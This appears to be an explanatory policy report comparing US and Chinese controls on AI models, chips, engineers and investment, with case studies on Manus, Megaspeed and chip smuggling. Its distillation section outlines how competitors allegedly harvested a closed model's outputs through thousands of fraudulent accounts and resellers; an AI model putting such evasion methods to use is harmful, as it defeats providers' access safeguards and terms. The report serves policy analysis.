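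| Cooperation | Runs 60 or more agents at once | 85 percent consistency, in no more than twice the time one agent needs |
| Use of tools | Works with 200 or more outside tools | 90 percent accuracy in choosing tools and 90 percent success when combining three or more |

A separate test covers systems that make fast decisions in changing conditions and beat more than 90 percent of humans at standard games. It is aimed at military uses, but Rong notes that it could also cover the technology behind the game-playing systems of companies such as Tencent and NetEase. The results of these agent tests depend heavily on which tasks the developer chooses. For example, an agent might divide office work correctly 85 percent of the time but laboratory work only 60 percent.

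The thresholds for controlling chip technology are low. The controls cover designs for processors, flash storage and memory that use features such as a 14-nanometre or newer process or advanced packaging. Cambricon, CXMT and Huawei's chip division could not freely sell their designs to a foreign partner, though they could still export finished chips. For computing clusters, the controls start at 10,000 accelerators and cover the technology for connecting the chips, scheduling traffic between them and keeping a training run going when some fail. For example, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell the complete design for a cluster of this size to a customer in the Middle East.

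### What developers could still do freely

The draft distinguishes between using a model and transferring its technology. According to MOFCOM's spokesperson, foreign customers could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and companies could put small versions on customers' devices. Neither would count as exporting the model's technology. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, but the developer could get an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud.

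Automatic licences would also cover Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad, have chips made in foreign factories or carry out joint research with foreign resources. The spokesperson said companies could generally export as soon as they filed. This would protect practices that help Chinese developers cope with American controls, such as sending a chip design to an overseas foundry.

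The controls would not apply to technology that is already public. A new open-source release would get an automatic licence, but a developer would still have to file before publishing a model above the thresholds.

### Four models under both sets of rules

Three Chinese models and one American model illustrate the tests. The former American control could have applied to the Chinese models only if their developers had used the American technology specified in its foreign-product rule. Fable 5, the American model, is not subject to Chinese law, so its entry in the China column shows how the draft would treat a similar Chinese model.

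| Model | China's draft | Former US control (4E091) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Over two trillion parameters, but the open version is exempt | Exempt as an open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | In the top ten, but exempt because the weights are public | Exempt as an open-weight model |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over two trillion parameters and closed, so it needs a licence | Covered only at 10²⁶ operations or more |
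| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed and probably in the top ten, so it would need a licence | Covered only at 10²⁶ operations or more |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the size test, so it meets a threshold only through its ranking. Rong points out that DeepSeek has already published the full weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Of the three Chinese models, the draft would clearly restrict only ERNIE 5.0. Baidu could still sell access to it abroad, but would need permission to give a foreign company the weights.

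The compute test is the hardest for outsiders to apply because developers seldom publish how many operations they used in training. This is one reason to have size and ranking tests too, although Baidu could also keep a closed model's size secret.

The two countries differ most sharply on whether a developer needs a licence to let foreigners use a model like Fable 5 online. China's draft would not require one. In June, the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreigners such access without one.

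### What the open-source exemption leaves uncontrolled

If China exempted open releases, the weights of many of its best models would be uncontrolled. American competitors and foreign armed forces could adapt them and run them on private servers, and MOFCOM would have no end user to check. A company that could not get a licence to sell a model to one foreign buyer might even publish it for everyone, although it could no longer offer the exclusivity that the buyer was paying for.

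The controls would still cover the sale of an AI company and much of what it keeps private, such as unpublished models and the software that runs a very large training cluster. A foreign company can use a finished model if it has the weights, but it can learn little from them about how to manage a training run on 10,000 chips. The exemption is unlikely to legalise new releases of banned technology, because an automatic licence cannot permit exports that the law bans outright.

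American rules have a similar gap, because the export regulations do not cover published technology and 4E091 never applied to open weights. But the most capable American models are closed, so a control on closed weights would have covered them. China's draft, by contrast, would miss most of the leading Chinese models that Rong discusses.

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the exemption would support an open-source ecosystem and help developing countries build their own AI. China also has commercial reasons for the exemption. Its developers are short of chips, but foreign customers who download a model run it on their own hardware, which is often American. Open release therefore lets a company such as Moonshot win users abroad without finding the computing power to serve them all. A ban would push those users towards American models.

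Under the automatic licence, MOFCOM would still learn about a major open release before it happened, and it could later make approval less automatic without rewriting the thresholds. The temporary registration rule may already have a similar effect. Read literally, it requires developers to register before publishing a new model that exceeds one of the limits, because an open-source licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology.

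## How does each government keep know-how from leaving?

The skills behind a model or a chip leave a country when engineers move abroad or a foreign company buys their employer. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the first one's answers. The United States mainly restricts what foreigners may learn, buy or receive funding for, while China increasingly restricts where its own engineers may travel and to whom its founders may sell their companies.

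### Deemed exports in practice

The American deemed-export rule treats explaining a controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export to that engineer's country. Suppose a Californian toolmaker wants to hire a Chinese citizen to improve an etching machine. It has to answer three questions:

1. **What will the engineer learn?** A drawing, source code or even a conversation counts as a release if it reveals controlled technology.
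2. **What is the engineer's legal status?** The rule doesn't cover US citizens, green-card holders or refugees. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence counts, so BIS would treat a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen as Canadian.
3. **Would the technology need a licence to go to China?** If so, the company needs one before the engineer sees it.

When the company applies for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, it must also tell the immigration authorities whether it needs an export licence. If it does, it must keep the engineer away from the controlled files and meetings until it has the licence.

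The US deemed-export rule has large gaps. It does not cover fundamental research or restrict what green-card holders can learn. An engineer who later passed controlled technology to a Chinese employer would still need a licence, but nobody can inspect what an engineer remembers. When BIS widened its chip controls in October 2023, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements, although older controls on some chipmaking technology still covered them.

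Trade-secret law gives the United States some further protection. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors can bring such cases whatever the engineer's nationality, but only after the files have been taken.

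### Visas and research funding

The United States also uses visas to control who has access to sensitive research. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. President Biden kept the ban, which CSET estimated could affect 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate degrees in science and engineering each year.

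Policy since then has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled.

Research-security rules apply to scientists already in the United States. They respond partly to Chinese recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered money and laboratories to scientists abroad, some of whom kept their American jobs. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 directed federal agencies to make grant applicants disclose foreign posts and funding, and to require security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. In 2022 Congress barred members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards.

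### Did the China Initiative drive scientists away?

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but it increasingly prosecuted academics for hiding Chinese funding or jobs. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021, and only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

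*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) surveyed 1,304 US-based academics of Chinese descent and found that about 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, when the prosecutions were in the news, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

A 2024 Stanford analysis tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their papers and found that departures from the United States rose by 75 percent after the initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures had been rising since 2010, as Chinese universities improved and offered better pay, and the pandemic disrupted the later years. The initiative probably sped up an existing trend, but these figures cannot show by how much.

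The effect on leading AI researchers seems to have been smaller. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tracked 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Many worked for companies and so did not depend on the federal grants that had exposed academics to investigation.

Keeping those researchers matters to the United States, but China now trains many of its own. A 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, so American visa and deemed-export rules could not have affected them.

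### China's travel limits on AI staff

Beijing worries about losing these home-trained engineers. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026, leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had long imposed such limits on managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields, but less often on employees of private companies.

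In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relaying the report, notes that the extension was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted staff. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek also asked some employees to hand in their passports.

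China has not published these approval requirements. It has published a separate set of rules on exit bans, State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
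| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security or interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after return to China |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another State Council department | No limit stated |

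The technology ground is the only one of the three without a stated length. Its standard of proof is also low, because officials need only find that a violation "may" endanger security. The text doesn't require a court conviction or an earlier penalty. Since October, MOFCOM has required companies to register transfers of the technologies on its draft list, and failing to do so could plausibly count as a violation.

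The deciding authority must normally tell the person in writing why it imposed the exit ban and how to challenge it. Article 6 lets the authority withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn of the ban only at the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that a person's job or employer is not enough to justify a ban under Order No. 841. On paper, this protects an engineer who has broken no rule. It also means the order does not explain the reported approval system, which applies to people because of their jobs and, in some cases, their marriages.

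CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on export controls, points out that China's older exit-entry law also lets officials stop foreigners from leaving on grounds set out in other laws. It says officials might use that power against foreigners who break export-control rules.

China's immigration authority told the state newspaper Global Times that the new order would not restrict normal travel (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). That is probably true for most travellers, but a small number of valuable people could respond in ways that hurt China. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by Prior, warns that a company cannot easily replace an engineer who refuses a foreign job for fear of an indefinite ban. Ambitious students might also leave before they become important enough to restrict, and those already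 abroad might stay there.

The United States does not require AI engineers at private companies to get permission to travel. Its closest equivalent is a rule that US citizens need a licence to help certain Chinese chip factories, which restricts their work abroad but not their travel.

### American limits on investment

A foreign company can gain engineers' know-how by buying the business that employs them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews such purchases for security risks. A 2018 law also lets it review some minority investments in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*).

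CFIUS can reopen a small deal long after it has closed. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up chip assets it bought from the New Jersey company Emcore in 2024 for about $3 million. According to the order, a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo.

American investment in China can also transfer know-how. China has plenty of capital, but the Treasury argues that American investors bring management help, contacts and access to talent. The Treasury's outbound-investment rule, which took effect in January 2025, therefore bans some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and requires investors to report others.

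For AI, the rule bans an investment if the developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. If training takes more than 10²³ operations but not more than 10²⁵, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate given earlier, so an American fund could have invested in a company developing it but would have had to report the deal. The ban applies regardless of the number of operations if the developer intends the system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance.

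The thresholds leave out companies that build products on other developers' models. The rule also exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, which rarely give an investor a say in how the company operates. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law, extended it to more technologies, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write the new regulations.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as research, and it runs on other companies' models. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* documents most of the steps:

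- **April 2022:** The company that will develop the early version of Manus starts up in Beijing.
- **2023:** A related company, also called Butterfly Effect, appears in Singapore.
- **March 2025:** Manus launches and quickly gains users.
- **April to May 2025:** The company raises $75 million in a funding round led by Benchmark, an American venture-capital firm.
- **Mid-2025:** It moves its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore.
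- **29 December 2025:** Manus announces that it is joining Meta. Press estimates put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.
- **8 January 2026:** MOFCOM says it will assess the deal under China's rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers.
- **March 2026:** Chinese officials reportedly bar Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, from leaving the country.
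- **27 April 2026:** China's investment-security office prohibits the acquisition and orders the companies to undo it.
- **11 August 2026:** Manus says it is separating from Meta and will delete some user data created since the deal.

By early September the founding team was again running Manus as an independent company, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Reuters reported in July that Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder.

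Prior says that Manus moved to Singapore to reach global markets and get around American investment restrictions. The move made the company easier for an American buyer to acquire, which alarmed Beijing. The price Meta paid, at least $19 million for each of Manus's 105 employees, suggests that it was buying a team and a fast-growing product more than physical assets.

China's legal argument depends on its 2020 review measures, under which foreign investment includes investing "indirectly" in China. The April decision referred to the "Manus project", not to the Singapore company. Chambers infers that officials treated the Beijing research, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. But the decision gave no reasons, so other founders cannot tell how extensive a foreign company's past ties to China must be to make it subject to review.

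Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks officials also worried that Meta would obtain controlled technology, but they never announced a finding that it had. According to Chambers, the most relevant entry in the technology catalogue covered AI interfaces designed for Chinese and minority languages, and public information does not show whether Manus used any. The investment review let Beijing stop the deal without determining whether it involved controlled technology. The draft catalogue's new entries on agents would give Beijing a more direct basis for stopping a similar deal.

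Beijing also had practical leverage. Xiao was in China and reportedly could not leave. Meta had reason to cooperate because advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion of revenue in 2024.

The deal had closed in December, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations before the order came, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The companies could return shares and delete data, but Meta's engineers would remember what they had learned from months of working with the Manus team. HieFo had owned Emcore's chip assets for even longer when Trump ordered it to sell them. In both cases, the government regained more control over the business than over the knowledge.

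### China's rules on investing abroad

New rules let Beijing intervene earlier, when a company moves its people and technology out of China. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) announced State Council Order No. 837, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Previous rules on outbound investment came mainly from individual ministries.

The order forbids investors to transfer controlled technology or related data by sending staff abroad or training people there, according to the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. It also covers individual residents for the first time, and officials can ban violators from investing abroad for up to three years. Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* adds that officials can continue security review throughout the life of an investment, including its sale, and can impose fines or order investors to unwind a deal.

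If its technology was controlled, a start-up that copied Manus's route could therefore break the rules by moving its engineers to Singapore, before any American buyer appeared. According to Rong, the catalogue identifies the technology companies must protect, and the investment order governs what they do with their people and shares.

Officials had been working on the order for more than a year when they published it in June 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, so they started at least six months before Meta announced its purchase of Manus. The Manus case may still have influenced the final text.

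China has also tightened scrutiny of incoming American investment, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). A Chinese AI developer seeking American investors may now face objections from both governments. Washington fears that the investors will strengthen the company, while Beijing fears that they will take its technology or eventually buy it.

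### How distillation works

A company can acquire some of a competitor's know-how through distillation, in which it trains its own model, the "student", on the outputs of the competitor's stronger model, the "teacher". The company only has to buy access to the teacher and doesn't have to hire anyone.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the best-known version in 2015. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising:

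loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

If the teacher model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the student model learns from all three numbers, whereas ordinary text would show it only the token the writer chose.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal the full probabilities, so a competitor has to work with the answers:

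1. It writes questions in areas where the teacher is strong, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers.

The competitor can also ask the teacher to grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as a training signal.

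In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how effectively a small model can learn from a larger one's output. It used its R1 reasoning model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained a much smaller Alibaba model on them. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of problems from a hard American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, it solved 47 percent.

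Distillation requires a strong student model and works best for skills that model can nearly perform already. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human judges by copying its confident style but gained little factual knowledge.

### Why chip and weight controls do not stop it

Controls on model weights do not prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, because the teacher's weights never leave its developer's servers. The competitor receives text, which export law does not clearly treat as controlled technology.

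Chip controls do not prevent the copying itself because the amount of data is small. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, they would have collected 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $480,000. Training a model of Kimi K2's size on them once would take:

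6 × 32 billion parameters × 32 billion tokens ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations

A cluster at the November 2026 limit for remote access could do this in under six hours, at the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier. The company still needs chips to build the student before distillation, to improve it afterwards and to run experiments. Anthropic makes this point in support of chip controls.

Model developers are the main defence. They can block suspicious accounts, verify customers' identities and hide the model's detailed reasoning. Each measure also burdens honest customers, who may have to hand over identity documents or lose a useful way to check the model's answers.

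### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The advisory made official a complaint that private companies had already raised, but such a warning does not itself restrict the companies it names.

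The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic's February disclosure. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly used resellers that spread their requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

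Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and patterns in the requests. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month, saying people linked to DeepSeek had disguised their location to reach OpenAI's models.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026. It is standard, and it is not illegal in itself. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows others to distil it. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models, and the officials' defence does not address the claim that the accused companies used fake accounts.

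Beijing may have its own reason to dislike the practice, which can send Chinese users' data to an American company. China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude, according to a September Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. China has less to fear from foreigners copying its models, because anyone can already download many of the best ones.

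### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Reuters reported in November 2026 that one unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

Anthropic's figures fit the second view slightly better. DeepSeek was one of China's strongest developers, yet it accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic found. If copied answers were the main source of progress, MiniMax, with nearly 80 percent, should have been far ahead. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted only the traffic to Claude that it detected, and a few well-chosen questions can help a developer more than millions of ordinary ones.

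DeepSeek's published research also points to other causes. The company trained an early version of R1 to reason by trial and error, without worked examples, and other developers have reproduced parts of the method. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged training its base model on web pages that contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

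A better test would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the outputs of American models and one without. Only the developers could run it, and those that broke another company's terms have good reason not to publish the result.

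## How well does each government enforce its controls?

Both governments catch smugglers but miss a good deal of smuggling. American prosecutors have brought cases over billions of dollars' worth of servers since 2025, but chips have kept reaching China in quantities that nobody can measure well. China has jailed mineral smugglers, but it gets more leverage from its licence applications. Officials learn from them who uses a material, and they can leave the applications unanswered.

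### How chips reach China

Sellers and inspectors look for Chinese customers, so a smuggler mainly has to hide who the customer is. Most of the American cases follow a similar pattern:

1. A company outside China, often in South-East Asia, orders servers from an American manufacturer or a reseller.
2. It says that it will use them itself, or names another user outside China.
3. After delivery, someone ships the servers on to China, or the company keeps them and rents them to Chinese customers.

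Until the November 2026 rule on remote access, Chinese developers could often legally rent servers abroad. An inspector who found them remotely using servers in Malaysia had therefore not necessarily found a violation.

The profits from smuggling AI servers into China are large. An eight-chip H200 server costs roughly $300,000 in the United States, but in late October 2026 it cost about $840,000 in mainland China. A smuggler could therefore make more than $500,000 on each server before paying for freight and middlemen. Tighter controls raise the Chinese price, which makes smuggling more profitable.

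Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they draw on court files, resellers' offers and press investigations and estimate how much these leave out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents covers a longer period, through 2025. The low end of Epoch's range is about a third of the computing power Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, and the high end is nearly double it. Smuggling clearly matters, but these estimates are too rough to show whether enforcement is improving.

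### The main prosecutions

The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged several people, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. They allege that the group set up replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China (*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026).

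On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. They say Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and used his own companies to hide the real customers. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. Liaw is awaiting trial, and prosecutors describe Shao and another defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, as fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). No court has yet tested the allegations.

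At $300,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 eight-chip servers, or 67,000 chips. If all of them were H100s or H200s and went to China, this one case would account for 4 to 23 percent of Epoch AI's estimate.

Other cases were smaller:

- **Singapore, February 2025:** Police charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million.
- **Florida, November 2025:** Prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, partly through a company that posed as a property business.
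- **Texas, December 2025:** Prosecutors announced that a businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Others allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). The departments also said that penalties across all export-control cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. A few settlements can produce such a jump. In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking machines it had sent to SMIC through South Korea. Fines deter a company like that, which has a U.S. business to protect, but do little to a front company that can close and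 reopen under another name.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from the Chinese company 7Road and received billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). In October 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton requested an investigation into whether Megaspeed had evaded U.S. export laws. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024.

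The two departments' joint statement gives the chronology. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then led a criminal investigation. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

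Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry in late 2025. That August, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials about the case and said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had allowed the contact, according to a New York Times report summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The staff refused to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasises the lawyer's approach, while *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a request from prosecutors.

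Both events may have happened without the first causing the second. Prosecutors often ask another agency to hold back to protect their evidence, but that explains a paused inquiry better than 17 months without a listing. BIS can list a company because of a risk, and by June 2025 the risk was serious enough for Nvidia to stop its own sales. Asked about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's role, President Trump said, "He might have delayed it."

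Former officials say dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips almost stopped in 2025 and frustrated Commerce investigators began taking cases to the FBI, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Most of these sources are unnamed, and a Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules". Singapore asked Washington for help with its own Megaspeed investigation in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance". The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not testify voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

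The November listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, several of them Megaspeed affiliates. BIS had to name the affiliates because it has suspended the rule that would extend restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim to have proved any. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba, which denies that Apex diverted chips. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing and is not a defendant in the December indictment.

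The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on sellers to check their customers, so a close relationship between a seller's chief executive and the head of a suspicious buyer could affect enforcement.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has roughly 500 to 600 employees to cover every controlled product, from chips to aircraft parts. Congress raised its budget from $191 million to about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the New York case.

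BIS depends heavily on end-use checks, in which an official visits a buyer to see whether the goods are there. It carried out about 1,500 in the 2023 fiscal year, across all products and countries. CNAS reported in 2025 that one export-control officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia. At five checks a week, that officer would cover about 250 sites a year. A smuggler might still pass a check by showing the officer replica servers.

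More inspectors would help, but they would not have solved the Megaspeed problem. BIS had already noticed the suspicious activity, visited the company and questioned its chief executive, but it did not reach a decision quickly.

### Chips that report their location

Some lawmakers want chips to reveal when they have moved. The Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. A common proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel:

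1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 15 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but excludes all of mainland China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because congestion can delay a signal even from a nearby chip. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so the main way to cheat would be to extract the chip's key.

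This would make replica servers much less useful, since a replica could not sign the number. But it would not reveal who was using a chip, so it would not detect Chinese customers using a Malaysian data centre. Chips on isolated networks could not reply, so BIS would have to decide whether a chip that failed to respond had been smuggled or belonged to, say, a bank that kept it offline for security. Chips already sold without the feature might never report.

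Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. When the company described it in December 2025, installation was optional, and smugglers have no reason to install it. Nvidia has opposed compulsory "kill switches" and backdoors, which it says hackers could exploit. That objection is strong against a device that can disable a chip remotely, but weaker against a timing test, which needs neither a user's data nor control over the chip. The commercial objection to tracking is harder to answer, because Chinese officials have already cited the tracking proposals as a reason to distrust Nvidia.

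### How China enforces its mineral controls

In May 2025 MOFCOM, customs, the police and the Ministry of State Security began a joint campaign against smuggling of strategic minerals, including gallium, germanium, antimony and some rare earths. Officials said smugglers used false declarations, hidden cargo and shipments through third countries. That December, Reuters reported that a Shenzhen court had convicted 27 people of smuggling more than 166 tonnes of antimony and sentenced the ringleader to 12 years in prison.

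Shipments through third countries are as much of a problem for China as for the United States. In December 2024, China banned sales to American buyers of antimony, which manufacturers use in flame retardants, batteries and ammunition. Over the next five months, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, according to customs records that Reuters examined. That was about as much as in the previous three years combined, though neither country mines much antimony. The ban also covers resellers, but a Thai trader with no staff or assets in China has little to fear from it.

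China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) tries to learn about the final customer before a shipment leaves. Companies applying for rare-earth licences in 2025 told the Financial Times that officials wanted details of their production and customers, and sometimes photographs of products and factories. This evidence makes it harder to invent an end user. It also gives the Chinese government information about foreign supply chains, and foreign companies worry that their trade secrets could reach Chinese competitors.

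Delaying an export licence can have the same effect as refusing it. MOFCOM's limit of 45 working days is about nine weeks, so a carmaker with four weeks' stock of magnets could run out five weeks before a decision was due. In September 2025 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China said that officials had resolved fewer than a quarter of some 140 applications its members had raised. Applicants can ask for reconsideration of a refusal, but they have little to challenge while an application is pending. Some of the delay may have been unintentional, since MOFCOM suddenly had to process many more applications, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay is deliberate.

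### What outsiders can check

American enforcement leaves a longer public record than Chinese enforcement. When BIS listed the chip designer Sophgo's companies, for instance, it named each one and gave its reasons, including the risk of diversion to Huawei, in a notice available through govinfo. Prosecutors must set out their allegations in an indictment, and defendants can answer them in court.

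The public record is incomplete because BIS keeps individual licence applications confidential and does not have to publish its "is informed" letters. The public learned about the Megaspeed pause from leaks, more than a year after the inspection.

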